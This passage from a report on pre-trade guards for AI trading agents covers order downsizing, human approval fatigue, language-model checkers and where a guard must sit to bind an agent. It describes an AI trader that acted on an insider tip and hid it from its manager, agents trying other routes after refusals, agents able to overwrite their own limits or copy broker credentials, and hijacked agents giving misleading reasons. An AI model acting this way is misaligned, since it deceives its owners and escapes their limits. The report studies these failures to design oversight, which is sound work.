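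Staff saw the rejected purchase and split it in two. They sent only the first part, for 2 million shares, before the closing auction ended. They saw the rejected sale only after the auction. The broker had therefore bought 2 million shares with no matching sale, and the purchase had pushed up the price. The price fell back the next morning, and the broker lost $2.7 million. Its monitoring system did not link the purchase and the sale, and nobody had told the staff that they belonged together. A guard that receives orders one at a time has the same problem unless the agent submits related orders as a group.

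Closing orders are also safer at full size, because a reduced order leaves the account holding part of a position that the agent has decided to close. SAE's worked example has a 20% notional cap and two-minute waits between orders. Under those limits, an account with a position at the full default size would need five orders and four waits to get out of an extreme market, which would take at least eight minutes. Caps that tighten under stress make this worse, because they are smallest when selling is most urgent.

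Very small orders may not be tradable at all. By default, SAE splits orders into five pieces in an extreme market. On an exchange with a $10 minimum, a $40 order would become five $8 orders, and the exchange would reject them all. A partial sale can also leave a remainder too small to sell, such as the last $5 of a $100 holding. Futures trade in whole contracts, so if a $60,000 hedge consists of two $30,000 contracts, a $20,000 cap doesn't allow even one. The guard should then report a denial, because an agent told "downsized" may record a hedge that does not exist.

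### When to refuse the whole order

Downsizing works for the purchase of stock A because each dollar cut from the order leaves the account with a dollar less at risk, and $8,000 of stock makes sense as a holding of its own. The hedge fails the first condition, and half of a paired trade fails the second. To test for both, the guard can compare three versions of the account: as it stands, after the full order, and after the reduced order. The guard can then proceed as follows:

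1. Treat orders that depend on each other as one proposal.
2. If the full proposal reduces the account's exposure without reversing it, allow it, even above the usual cap on order size. Limits such as the list of permitted instruments still apply.
3. If the proposal adds risk and breaks a cap, reduce all its parts in the same proportion. Pass the result if the exchange will accept it and the account can later close it.
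4. Otherwise, deny the whole proposal and, if a different version could pass, return it to the agent with the reason.

Returning an order to the agent can produce solutions that shrinking it can't. Suppose an outer limit caps the short at $20,000. If the guard gives the agent that figure, the agent can propose to sell $40,000 of the shares and short $20,000 of the rest, which leaves the same $20,000 of exposure as the original plan. The guard could not have found this solution by shrinking the short, because it includes an order the agent had not proposed.

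However, prices may fall while the agent revises its order. For an existing holding, the guard can allow the $20,000 short immediately and tell the agent that $60,000 is still exposed. It shouldn't do this for a new pair of trades, because the account stays in cash while the agent revises them.

The guard also needs a limit on the number of attempts. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide on agents' permissions, notes that agents look for another route after a refusal. One interviewee refused several requests, saw the agent continue with a different approach, and could not tell whether it still respected the boundary. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) says the coding tool returns to manual approval after its automatic check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. A trading guard could also return to manual approval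 after repeated blocks, or stop accepting new positions until the owner has looked.

### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

The rule so far would still mishandle an order that is large by mistake. On 2 May 2022, a UK public holiday, a trader at the same Citigroup broker meant to sell $58 million of European shares as a hedge. The trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of index units instead of the field for dollars, and each unit was worth more than $7,600. This created a basket of sell orders for 349 stocks, worth $444 billion in total. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), from the Financial Conduct Authority, which polices conduct in UK markets, traces what happened to them:

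| Stage | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as the trader entered it | 349 | $444 billion |
| Left after hard limits in the order-entry system | 291 | $196 billion |
| Accepted by the trading algorithm | 284 | $189 billion |
| Left after the algorithm's controls suspended others | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Sold before the trader cancelled | Parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

The trader cancelled the order 14 minutes after placing it. So little had sold by then because the algorithm was due to spread the sales over the day. In the first five minutes, an index of European shares outside the UK had fallen to just over 4% below its previous close. Citigroup lost $48 million, and the two regulators later fined it about £62 million.

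The hard limits, which no trader could override, removed 56% of the basket's value, but the remainder was still more than 3,000 times the intended trade. It was also a poor hedge, because removing the orders above $2 billion or 200 million shares meant the basket no longer matched the index. The limits blocked each oversized order individually and let the others through. Yet 58 orders that each broke a hard limit, in a basket meant to be worth $58 million, were strong evidence that the whole basket was wrong.

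The FCA concludes that a hard limit on the basket's total value would have prevented the incident by cancelling the whole basket. Citigroup's New York desk had had such a limit since 2013, set at $4 billion by the time of the error, and London adopted the same figure eleven days after the error. If the system had downsized the basket to $4 billion instead, it would have sold 69 times what the trader wanted. A guard for an AI agent should likewise deny a request that is many times its cap, since the size suggests a mistake or an attack and is a poor guide to how much the account should trade. The operator has to judge where to set that threshold, and might choose ten times the cap.

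Even a $4 billion limit catches only enormous errors. If the trader had added one zero, the $580 million order would have passed. A better check for such slips is to require the size in two forms. The example agent proposes "100 shares, or $5,000", and the guard can multiply the shares by an independent price to see whether the figures agree. The Citigroup trader's screen had a field that should have done something similar, but its price feed was down and the software used −1 as the price. The field therefore showed minus 58 million, which had the digits the trader expected. If a guard has no price, it should deny the order.

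A pop-up also listed 711 messages, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. The PRA counts 65 that reported hard blocks, while the rest were soft warnings that the trader could dismiss. A soft limit of $100 million on the whole basket had triggered, but its message was at the bottom of the list and, because of the missing data, gave no figure. Without reading the list, the trader chose "Override soft warnings" instead of "Cancel all", the only other option. A second pop-up then showed the correct value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

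### Asking a person

A guard can also hold an order until a person decides, instead of allowing, downsizing or denying it. This makes sense when the decision depends on something outside the mandate. For example, Zhang at first had to approve each change that AllPath proposed to its own trading strategies after its nightly review. He approved four and rejected two. Both rejected changes had passed every check in the code, but he disagreed with the agent about the market, which a cap could not have resolved. But Zhang knew the system well and had only six proposals to consider in two and a half weeks.

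Reviewers who get many requests do much worse, at least in software development, where most of the evidence comes from. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to work with its coding agent and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic had an interest in this result, because it published the figures to support its automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also had little to lose, because they were not working on their own projects.

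In the same study, the automatic check missed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the human testers refused six of those. If people review a trading agent's orders in the same way, asking them to check the orders the guard has passed would catch few of the guard's mistakes.

Survey evidence suggests that careful people also approve agents' actions without a close look. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents, and 64% said they often approve at least one type of action this way. The figure was 61% among those who carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes and 67% among the others, which is not a reliable difference. Users who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents were more likely to approve without a close look than those who did not (70% against 43%). The answers are self-reported,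 and the sample does not represent developers in general.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) provides the closest evidence to an investor's situation. In the study, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching ones. They did far better than Anthropic's testers, but they had fewer requests to review, and the requests were in plain language and stated any amount of money involved. Even so, 12 of the 34 people in this group approved $12 of unrequested travel insurance, and 11 approved a $25 lounge pass.

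Another group in the experiment first set standing rules by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action. For spending money, 31 of 35 people chose "ask". When the requests arrived, 19 of those 31 approved the insurance and 19 approved the lounge pass. This group blocked about 20 percentage points less of the unrequested activity than the group asked to approve each action. The comparison is imperfect because some participants joined the rules group without random assignment and only those who had chosen "ask" saw the requests. It still suggests that an owner who answers "ask me" to every question about the mandate is postponing the decisions and may make them less carefully later. *Let the Agent Do It?* adds that repeated approvals may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving, so a guard should not loosen its limits just because the owner keeps clicking "yes".

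The content of the approval request probably matters too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of trouble with agents that handle files. In 31 of them, the approval request was uninformative, typically because it showed a command without its effect on the files. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspect the exact changes to their code were less likely to approve actions without scrutiny for four of the seven types in the survey, including destructive commands. This is only a correlation, but a trading guard can easily provide the equivalent by showing the account before and after the order. For example, "Sell 60,000 of this contract" is easier to judge if the request adds, "A 10% fall would cost you $2,000 instead of $8,000."

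An order can stop making sense while it waits for approval, so Zhang's approval screens show the price that triggered it, the current price, the change between them, and whether the market is open. His approval links work only once and expire after 24 hours, a time limit that suits a change of strategy better than a cryptocurrency trade. Whatever the deadline, the guard should check the caps again after the person approves.

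People may also review a plan more critically than a single step. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans its coding agent presents but only 3% of its individual requests. Users may reject a plan for reasons unrelated to danger, such as taste, so the difference does not prove that they spot more dangers in plans. Still, an owner could reasonably approve a strategy and budget for the week and leave the individual orders to the guard.

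A person's approval should not override the hard limits. Wang and Saxena found that two broker connections, from Interactive Brokers and TradeStation, required the customer to approve every order, but an approved options order could still expose the account to unlimited loss. They write that human review bounds "how often the agent acts rather than how much one order can lose". The guard should ask a person only about orders it would be allowed to pass, and refuse the rest.

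A guard that asks a person also needs a rule for when nobody answers. A proposal to buy can lapse, since the account is no worse off than before. If a proposal to close a losing position lapses, the loss can keep growing. The owner should record in the mandate beforehand which such exits the guard may pass without asking.

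## Can a guard judge whether a trade is what the user wanted?

The owner of the example account needs most of the money for a house in spring, but the mandate does not mention this, so a $5,000 purchase of stock A passes every check described so far. If the owner had told the agent, "Keep this fairly safe, I need most of it in spring," a program that compares numbers could not use that instruction, but a language model could read it and might well object to putting more money into a single stock. A guard that uses a model can therefore take some account of what the owner meant, but it is also exposed to the model's mistakes.

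### Where rules and language models go wrong

Rules work well when the user's wishes can be stated as names and numbers. On a blockchain, for example, an address is a long string of characters, and a few wrong ones can send money to a different program. A rule compares the address with the correct one character by character, so it catches any difference. But a rule cannot check whether a stock is "fairly safe" until somebody defines safety as a number.

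Language models can interpret such words, but they still fail checks that code gets right every time. *ReguSim* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave four recent models 256 orders that another model had placed in a simulated market. The simulator's code had rejected half of them. Each model was shown the rules, the account's state and the order, and decided whether the order was acceptable. Claude Fable approved about 6% of the rejected orders, GPT-6 Astra 12%, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 18% and Kimi K3 20%. In every wrong approval, the account lacked the necessary cash or shares, or the order exceeded the leverage limit. A checker has to work out these violations from the account's balances. None of the wrong approvals involved the limit on daily price moves or the ban on reselling shares the same day.

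Models also struggle to check a whole portfolio against a mandate, one of the tasks in *FinSkillBench* (Bek, Bok and Sun, 2026). Eight models, most of them a generation older, averaged 0.60 out of 1 without tools. With written procedures and tested scripts, they averaged 0.78, which is still too low for a guard.

### Arbiter's graph of checks

An obvious response is to have code do the comparisons and a model read the rest. Arbiter, a guard for cryptocurrency transactions from the company Navalabs, works this way. Yao, Jagannath and colleagues presented it in *Auditable LLM Arbiter for DeFi Security* at a workshop of the NDSS security conference in February 2026.

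Arbiter is for services where the user describes an outcome and a separate program, the *solver*, takes the agent's place and builds the transaction. In one of the paper's examples, a user wants to swap 1,500 USDC, a token worth about a dollar, for at least 0.50 WETH, a token that tracks the cryptocurrency ether. A faulty solver sets the minimum at 0.48. The blockchain would accept that transaction because it is valid, and the user could lose 0.02 WETH, or about $60 at the requested price.

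Arbiter first extracts the operation, tokens, amounts, fee limit and deadline from the request and the transaction. It then runs its checks as a *directed acyclic graph*, a network in which each check waits for the ones it depends on and no chain of checks loops back on itself. The graph for Compound, a lending service, has 19 checks. Code performs 14 of them and the language model GPT-4o performs five, in this order:

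1. Seven checks run at once. Code compares the type of operation (a deposit must not become a withdrawal), validates the format and the computing fee, screens addresses against sanctions lists and tokens against lists of scams, and looks for risky settings such as a rushed deadline. The model looks for manipulative wording in the request.
2. Code compares the token, amount, total fee and deadline with the request. It also checks the sequence of steps, the size of the spending permission and whether the contract address really belongs to Compound.
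3. Code checks the slippage limit, and the model judges whether the transaction as a whole matches the request.
4. The model looks for subtle tampering with the transaction's settings.
5. The model checks that the transaction meets all the user's requirements and that its parts are consistent.

Many of the early checks are *critical*. If one fails, Arbiter refuses the transaction immediately and skips the remaining stages. The model's overall judgement in stage 3 therefore cannot override a wrong amount. Skipping stages also saves time, although one model call starts in the first stage regardless of the rule results. The paper does not explain how Arbiter combines failures of the other checks.

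Arbiter records a short reason for each failed check. In one case, a user asked to repay about 35,003 USDC, but the transaction was addressed to an address ending in 751f instead of 7563. Arbiter refused it with the reason "Protocol/target mismatch detected."

These reasons are less accurate than the decisions. Among transactions that Arbiter should have refused, its main reason matched the check in the benchmark's label in 51% of cases on Compound, 53% on the exchange Uniswap and 27% on a third service, CoW Protocol. It matched the broad category in 68% to 75% of cases. In many of the mismatches, Arbiter and the benchmark classified the same fault differently. For example, the benchmark labels the wrong address above as manipulation, while Arbiter called it a technical error. An owner could use such a log to find what was wrong with an order, but it may be unreliable for counting types of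 attack.

### The INTENT-TX-18K benchmark

To test Arbiter, Yao and colleagues built INTENT-TX-18K, a dataset of 18,000 request-transaction pairs. They started with 6,000 real transactions made in June 2025, 2,000 from each service. A language model wrote the request that would have led to each transaction, copying every number exactly. A second step rephrased some requests to sound like, for example, a cautious investor or a professional trader. The researchers then created mismatched pairs, usually by changing one detail, such as the token, the amount or the deadline. After a model and human annotators removed unclear cases, the dataset had 4,500 pairs that Arbiter should accept and 13,500 that it should refuse.

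| Method | Accuracy on Compound | Accuracy on CoW | Accuracy on Uniswap | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 44% | 83% | 66% | 0.001 seconds |
| GPT-4o, one prompt | 64% | 61% | 69% | 2 to 7 seconds |
| GPT-4o, majority of five answers | 70% | 62% | 70% | 7 to 14 seconds |
| GPT-4o, five steps in sequence | 62% | 60% | 73% | 7 to 15 seconds |
| Arbiter | 97% | 96% | 99.9% | 5 to 7 seconds |

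Since three quarters of the pairs are bad, a guard that refused everything would score 75%, more than any of the model-only methods scored. The rules beat that figure only on CoW, where they also refused almost half of the good transactions. Arbiter's false-block rate was 0.4% on Compound, 0.1% on Uniswap and 9% on CoW. It let through 0.1% to 3% of the bad transactions.

On Compound, rules alone caught every sanctioned address and illegitimate token but only 36% of the transactions that departed from the request. A single GPT-4o prompt caught 86% of those departures, but only 52% of the technical faults and a third of the sanctions and token cases. Splitting the model's work into five steps did not reliably help, probably because a mistake in one step carried over into the next.

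The comparison cannot show that the language model accounts for the gap between rules alone and Arbiter, because the rules-only method also used a simple parser and fewer checks than Arbiter's own code. It caught just 41% of the technical faults on Compound, a poor result for faults that software is well suited to catch. A fairer test would run Arbiter with its five model checks switched off, but the paper does not report one. It does report results with a much smaller model, Llama-8B, in place of GPT-4o. Accuracy was still 88% on departures from the request and 94% on technical faults, but it fell to 49% on adversarial cases, so a strong model seems to matter mostly for those.

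Some of the adversarial cases have little to do with whether the trade matches what the user wanted. In one, the user asks to repay 6.287122 USDC, send the transaction privately and skip the slippage checks "to maximize profit". The transaction repays exactly that amount within the fee limit, but the benchmark's correct answer is to refuse because the request itself looks manipulative. The warning signs are also debatable. The paper treats asking to broadcast publicly as suspicious in one place and asking to send privately as suspicious in another, though traders often send privately to stop others from trading ahead of them.

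The benchmark's requests are also far more complete than what people normally say. One reads, "I'll deposit 9.000026 USDC today and keep total fees under 0.000325 ETH." A model wrote each request from the finished transaction, so the request contains nearly everything the guard needs. Arbiter's scores therefore show that a guard can find discrepancies between an order and a precise instruction, but give little evidence of whether it can apply a vague one such as "keep this fairly safe". An agent that trades by itself for weeks gets no instruction for each order, so the guard can only compare its orders with what the owner said at the start.

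### Turning plain words into limits

A guard could use a language model to reread the owner's sentence before every trade, or to translate the sentence into numerical limits for code to enforce. Xia and colleagues point out that translation brings randomness into a layer that people expect to behave the same way every time. *Prose2Policy (P2P)* (2026), which describes a system for translating access rules into code, acknowledges that repeated runs on the same text may produce different code, even when each version is valid.

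Suppose one run turns the owner's sentence into a 10% cap on any single stock, and another turns it into a rule that $80,000 must stay in cash until April. The account holds $12,000 of A and $88,000 in cash. The $5,000 purchase breaks the first rule, because A would make up 17% of the account, but satisfies the second, because $83,000 would remain in cash. A guard that translated the sentence again for every order could refuse the purchase in the morning and allow it in the afternoon, even if neither the account nor the market had changed.

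Translating the owner's description into limits once, when the account is set up, removes that inconsistency. *OpenPM* (2026), a test system for agents that manage portfolios, does this. "Conservative" always means at most 5% in any one company and 10% in cash, while "balanced" allows 10% per company and "aggressive" 25%. If the owner writes something freer, such as "a cautious retiree", a model converts it into the same kinds of limit and reports how confident it is. The system flags an unclear or contradictory description and falls back on "balanced". That default is too loose for real money, since it could double the permitted holding in any one company for a retiree whose description was badly worded. It would be safer to ask the owner, or to use the strictest setting until the owner answers.

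A fixed translation can still be wrong, and then the guard makes the same mistake on every order. *NOMOS*, a preprint by three company employees (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026), measured how often this happens when a model turns customer-service policies into rules for an agent's tools. The model's output varied even with its randomness setting at zero, so they ran each translation five times and kept the rules that a majority of runs produced. Automatic checks found structural defects in 37% of the candidate rules for an airline and 13% for a retailer. One rule blocked every tool, including the login tools, until the customer had logged in.

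Voting removes occasional slips but not a misreading that the model repeats. In one case, the model misread a telecom policy's instruction to check that a bill is overdue before requesting payment, and turned it into a ban on requesting payment while a bill was overdue. The rule was well formed, so it passed the structural checks. Yu and colleagues found the error by replaying old sessions, in which the rule would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests in conversations that had ended successfully. A trading guard could misread "sell B only after it has fallen 10%" in the same way and block the sales the owner wanted.

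Another way to catch misreadings is to turn each rule back into English and compare it with the original. Habib, Zhang and Haider (2026) tried this in *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs*, on 714 sentences about who may use which records. Their system translated 95.7% of the sentences faithfully and made errors in the other 31. A second model call and a few simple rules compared each back-translation with its source and flagged 10.5% of the sentences, about 75, for a person to review. These included 26 of the 31 errors, so the review is worth the person's time, but the other five wrong rules would have gone into force unflagged.

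An investor's mandate has perhaps ten rules instead of 714, so the owner can review them all. Showing example orders along with the English text would make the review easier. For the cash rule, the guard could show that it would allow a $5,000 purchase of A today and reduce a $10,000 one to $8,000. For the rule about B, it could show one sale before the 10% fall and one after it, which would make a reversed rule easy to spot. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) defines the ideal as the plain text and the formal rules giving the same answer in every situation the system can reach. Nobody can check every situation by hand, but a few orders on either side of each limit cover the most likely errors. The guard can keep these orders as a fixed test set, as Xia and colleagues also recommend for checking translations, and rerun it whenever the rules change.

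Once the owner has confirmed the limits, code enforces them and no model needs to interpret the sentence again. The owner reads carefully once, instead of approving orders all week with fading attention. If the owner later rewrites the sentence, they need to confirm the new limits, especially any that are looser.

Some of an owner's wishes are lost when they are translated into rules, because the guard has no data on them. The enforcement software that Habib and colleagues used cannot evaluate a condition such as "after registration closes". Their ordinary export keeps the condition only as a comment, which has no effect, so the permission becomes unconditional. A stricter export drops the permission. A trading guard needs the stricter approach. If the owner allows purchases of A "once my bonus has arrived" and the guard cannot check whether it has, the guard should deny them.

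Confirmation does not protect a wish the owner never expressed, and *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) notes that enforcement cannot recover it either. A language model could be more useful as an interviewer than as a judge. Before the account opens, it could ask when the owner will need the money, how large a loss would be unbearable, and whether there are companies the owner refuses to hold. When asked about timing, the owner would have mentioned the house, and that answer could have become a limit.

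### The agent's own explanation

A model could also read the agent's reason for the trade, which is included in the proposal. An agent can act on one reason and report another, so the stated reason may be misleading even though it looks like the most direct evidence of what the agent is trying to do.

In *Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure* (2023), Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn had GPT-4 play a stock trader at a simulated company that needed better results. The model received a tip about a coming merger, knowing that management disapproved of insider trading. It often traded on the tip and then usually hid the tip from its manager when it reported the trade. The experiment shows that such concealment can happen, but GPT-4 is several generations old, so the result does not measure how often current models do it.

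An explanation can also be wrong without any attempt to deceive. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) calls an explanation *faithful* if it identifies all the factors that caused the decision and correctly describes how they led to it. Evidence on newer models is mixed. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites an earlier comparison in which three models trained to reason at length were substantially more faithful than ordinary ones, but that comparison used only multiple-choice questions with hints that encouraged the model to agree with the user. *TriEx* (2026) had language models play poker and compared their explanations with the odds and their actual moves. Most explanations of the opening decisions were faithful, but after-the-fact justification increased sharply as the game became more complex. A trade that depends on news, prices and existing positions probably resembles the later stages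 more than the opening.

Training can make an agent's explanations better supported by evidence. *Loyal Agents* (2026) trains agents to protect the people they act for. Among correct decisions, the average score for how well the cited evidence supported the agents' claims rose from 0.76–0.81 to 0.94–0.99. But a model can cite strong evidence that played no part in its choice. In one of the paper's test settings, the most common error was to read the evidence correctly and then draw a conclusion that did not follow. For example, Company A's profits may have beaten the forecasts, but buying more of A may still be a bad idea for somebody who needs the money in spring.

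*ReguSim* provides a more obvious example, from a simulated Chinese exchange where prices may move at most 10% a day. DeepSeek V4 Pro, acting as a trader, wrote that a stock had risen 15.4%, "far exceeding the 10% daily band". It then tried to sell 900 shares at that price and wrote that the order complied with all the rules, but the simulator rejected it.

Such a declaration may lead a guard to approve an order it should reject. Luo and colleagues tested this by showing their four models the same 256 orders again, this time with the trader's reasoning and claims of compliance. Of the 128 orders that the simulator had rejected, Claude Fable wrongly approved 19, up from 8. When the researchers added an instruction to check the order explicitly, the number fell to 2. Claude Fable approved every order that the simulator had accepted in all three versions, so the instruction reduced wrong approvals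 without causing wrong rejections. Neither the trader's reasons nor the instruction had a clear effect on the other three models. The trader had not written its reasons to fool a guard, and a hijacked agent that did so might mislead guards more often.

### Letting a reason count against an order

A guard can safely use the agent's stated reason as grounds for more caution. The agent may say that it is reducing risk while its order buys more stock, or cite a profit figure that the company's accounts contradict. It may also admit to something the owner forbids, such as acting on a tip or following an instruction it found on a web page. In a negotiation in *Loyal Agents*, an agent's only reason for going ahead was a claim of scarcity that the other side had made up. A guard that recognised where the claim came from would have had good cause to stop the deal. If the guard is wrong in such a case,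 the owner loses an opportunity to a false block.

A guard should never loosen a decision because of the agent's stated reason, since the agent can write anything. If the words "this is a hedge" raised the cap on order size, a hijacked agent would include them. The guard can instead check the account's positions to see whether an order is a hedge. The guard that Yu and colleagues built follows a similar principle. It accepts facts only from tool results and the user's own messages, so an agent's claim that "the user has approved this transfer" has no effect.

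The trading system in *Governed Self-Evolution for Autonomous Investing* (2026) applies this asymmetry to the model's whole role. Fixed rules check each plan first. A language model acting as risk manager can then reject, change or scale down the plan, but it cannot approve anything the rules blocked. If the model fails to answer properly, the system rejects the plan. Because the model can change a plan, a careful design would run the rules again afterwards. Given what happened to Claude Fable, it would also have the model judge the order before seeing the agent's reason, and use the reason only to look for further objections.

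The same system also requires the agent to name, with each position, a condition that would prove its thesis wrong. For stock A, this might be a fall in next quarter's profits. A guard could then refuse further purchases of A if profits fall, whether or not the thesis was the agent's real reason for buying.

This caution has two limits. An agent that learns from refusals may start to give blander reasons if candid ones get its orders blocked, so the lack of an alarming reason is weak evidence that an order is sound. A suspicious reason also should not normally stop a sale that closes a risky position, because the account may need the exit whatever the agent's reason. A sale based on inside information is an exception, since it may be illegal even though it reduces risk. The guard should hold that sale for a person to decide.

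## Where must the guard sit for its decision to bind the agent?

The owner of the example account could put the $20,000 limit per stock in any of four places: the agent's instructions, the agent's own program, a separate service that alone holds the account's credentials, or the broker's server. The $15,000 purchase of stock A breaks the limit wherever the limit is placed. The places differ in who can change the limit and whether the agent can buy the shares anyway.

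| Place of the check | Who can change the limit | Can an order reach the market without the check? |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's instructions | The owner and, in effect, anyone whose text sways the model | Yes, whenever the model misreads or ignores the instruction |
| Agent's own program | Anyone who can edit or restart the program, which may include the agent | Yes, through code that skips the check or by using the program's credentials directly |
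| Separate service that alone holds the credentials | Whoever administers the service | Only if the agent has some other access to the account |
| Broker's server | The broker, and the customer for optional limits | No, provided the check is switched on and covers that kind of order |

### Limits inside the agent

An instruction such as "never hold more than $20,000 of one stock" works only if the model follows it. If the model misreads the holding as $2,000, it may order $15,000 more and report that it kept to the limit. Text on a web page can also lead the model to make an exception, because the model receives both the instruction and the page as text. In Help Net Security's *Stop watching what AI agents say and start watching what they do*, Ariel Assaraf argues that a system prompt can describe a boundary but cannot enforce it. Assaraf runs Coralogix, which sells monitoring software, so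 he has an interest in the argument. His example is a Gemini agent that entered three real computer systems during a security test. A configuration error had given it internet access, and no control outside the model stopped it.

Some companies present instructions to the agent as safety features. CrossTrade, which connects agents to the trading platform NinjaTrader 8, advertises three layers of safety. Its server enforces one of them, a read-only permission that blocks orders. The other two, checking the account first and waiting for the user's confirmation, are instructions in a recommended prompt. *Agent Quickstart*, a guide for agents published by the US broker tastytrade, states that trading with real money requires explicit human approval, but an agent with real credentials could trade without it.

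Code in the agent's program compares numbers more reliably than a model does, but it has no effect on orders that bypass it. Wang and Saxena found limits on order value and quantity in the code of Webull's agent interface, but neither function that validates options orders used them. The open-source agent OpenProphet keeps all its limits in one object, which the agent can overwrite with a single call. The cryptocurrency exchange Kraken requires an agent to send "acknowledged: true" with each order or withdrawal, unless the user has turned this off. Kraken describes this as a gate that does not rely on the agent's judgement alone, although the agent itself supplies the acknowledgement.

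Even a check that covers every order fails if the agent can read the program's broker credentials. Many people run trading agents inside coding tools that can open files and run commands, so an agent could copy the credentials from a settings file and send its order straight to the broker.

Two of the projects that Wang and Saxena examined avoid much of this by running the fixed rules before the model. In alpaca-options-agent, a hackathon entry that trades simulated money, code builds and checks each trade, and the model can only decline it. Theta Desk runs ten checks before it calls the model, which then has a single chance to veto the trade. Because the model never writes an order, it can't write a bad one, but it also can't suggest a trade that the rules didn't produce, such as selling some shares instead of hedging them.

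### A service that holds the credentials

A separate service can be both the guard and the executor, so the agent never has the credentials. Assaraf describes a similar arrangement for business software in general, with a checkpoint between the agent and its tools.

Keeping the credentials away from the agent limits its orders only if the service also checks those orders. Tria's *MCP security model* describes a server that hides its keys from the model and gives the model no way to withdraw funds. The model can still place orders in any market and of any size that the trading venue accepts. This design protects against theft but would allow the $15,000 purchase of stock A.

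The service also has to be the agent's only route to the account. If the owner also connects the agent to the broker's own interface, or lets it use a browser logged in to the broker's website, the agent can bypass the guard. One simple test is to switch off the guard and tell the agent to buy one cheap share. If the purchase goes through, the agent has another route to the account. Assaraf recommends harder tests, including planted instructions, disguised commands and attempts to reach a forbidden result in several steps. The guard passes if nothing happens outside it and the log records the attempt.

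The owner should change the limits through a login the agent does not have. If the limits are in a file in the agent's working folder, the agent can raise them, and running the guard as a separate service adds little protection.

A service of this kind doesn't automatically receive records of trades made elsewhere. Suppose the owner buys $6,000 of stock A in the broker's app, which raises the holding to $18,000. A guard that relies on its own tally would still have the holding at $12,000 and allow another $8,000, taking the actual holding to $26,000. So the guard should get the current holdings from the broker before each decision.

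### Checks at the broker

The broker receives every order for the account, whoever sends it, and keeps the official record of the account's holdings. One broker can also limit many agents at once. Alpaca, for example, refuses uncovered options, which are sold without an offsetting holding and can lead to unlimited losses. Wang and Saxena found 215 open-source projects for trading options with language models, and 136 of them name Alpaca. Its refusal applies to any of these projects that trade through it, regardless of their own code. Two other projects, schwab-mcp and tasty-agent, do not check whether an option is covered, so their potential losses depend on what the customer's account permits.

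Brokers must run some checks by law. In the US, Rule 15c3-5, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2010, applies to brokers that trade on an exchange or alternative trading system or give others access to one. Their systems must:

- reject orders that would exceed pre-set credit or capital thresholds, added up for each customer and for the broker itself
- reject orders outside appropriate price or size limits, either one at a time or over a short period, and orders that look like duplicates
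- block orders that break legal requirements applying before entry, or that are for securities the customer may not trade
- give access only to people and accounts the broker has approved.

The rule sets no figures, so each broker chooses its own thresholds. The checks must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply. As an exception, a broker may hand over certain regulatory checks to a customer that is itself a registered broker-dealer, but not the credit and size limits. So neither a retail customer nor the customer's agent can take over these limits.

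In the EU, Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/589 governs investment firms that use algorithmic trading, in which a computer decides details of an order such as its timing, price or size with little or no human involvement. Article 15 requires limits on each order's price, value and volume, and on the number of messages the firm sends to an exchange. The firm must also set market and credit risk limits that reflect its capital, strategy and experience. After running a strategy a set number of times, the system must switch itself off until a designated staff member turns it back on.

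A firm may override a block only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. Its risk management function must verify the override, and a designated person must authorise it. Article 12 adds an emergency function that can cancel all of the firm's unexecuted orders.

Under Article 20, a firm that lets clients send orders directly to an exchange under the firm's trading code must pass those orders through its own controls, separate from any the client runs. Only the firm may set or change the limits. Under both the US and EU rules, then, whoever places the orders should not control the limits on them.

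These rules mainly protect the broker and the market, and they do not require the broker to enforce the owner's mandate. A broker could accept the example account's $15,000 purchase without breaching Rule 15c3-5, because the account has $88,000 in cash. The US rule also covers only securities, so it leaves out futures and much cryptocurrency trading. The EU regulation binds investment firms, and an ordinary retail app usually does not give customers the direct access that Article 20 covers, so it is unclear how much of the regulation applies when a private investor connects an agent to such an app. An owner who wants a personal limit enforced needs a broker that offers one, or a separate guard that checks orders before they reach the broker.

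### NinjaTrader's limits on the whole account

NinjaTrader, a futures broker, offers optional limits of this kind. NinjaTrader (2026) announced its connection for agents on 9 September, and its documentation describes a beta version that trades only with simulated money. According to NinjaTrader's *Pre-Trade Risk*, the server first checks whether the account may trade the product. The order then goes to the same risk engine as the customer's own orders. The engine checks the margin, the order size, the resulting position, and whether the market is open. These checks cover the whole account, so a position that the customer opened by hand uses up part of the agent's allowance.

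The customer can also set limits for one agent's connection. NinjaTrader's *Authentication & Access* lists caps on how many contracts the account may hold and how many it may trade in a session, either overall or for particular products. If the customer names any product, the agent can open positions only in the products named. These limits never block an order that only closes a position. The customer edits them in the account settings. The agent cannot look them up, but when an order breaks a limit, the refusal gives the limit's name and current value.

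All these connection limits are off until the customer sets them. They are also set in contracts, not dollars, and contracts vary widely in size. A micro contract on the S&P 500 share index is a tenth the size of the E-mini contract, so a cap of five contracts allows ten times as much exposure in E-minis as in micros. Separate caps for each product solve this.

The account also has broader settings, such as daily loss limits and the thresholds at which NinjaTrader closes positions automatically. The agent can change these if the customer grants it permission to manage risk settings. NinjaTrader's *Overview* suggests asking the agent to set a $500 daily loss limit, but an agent that can set a limit may also be able to raise it later. Withholding the permission and setting the limit by hand is safer. The caps on the connection would still hold if the agent loosened the account settings, because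 an order has to satisfy both.

### Robinhood's separate account

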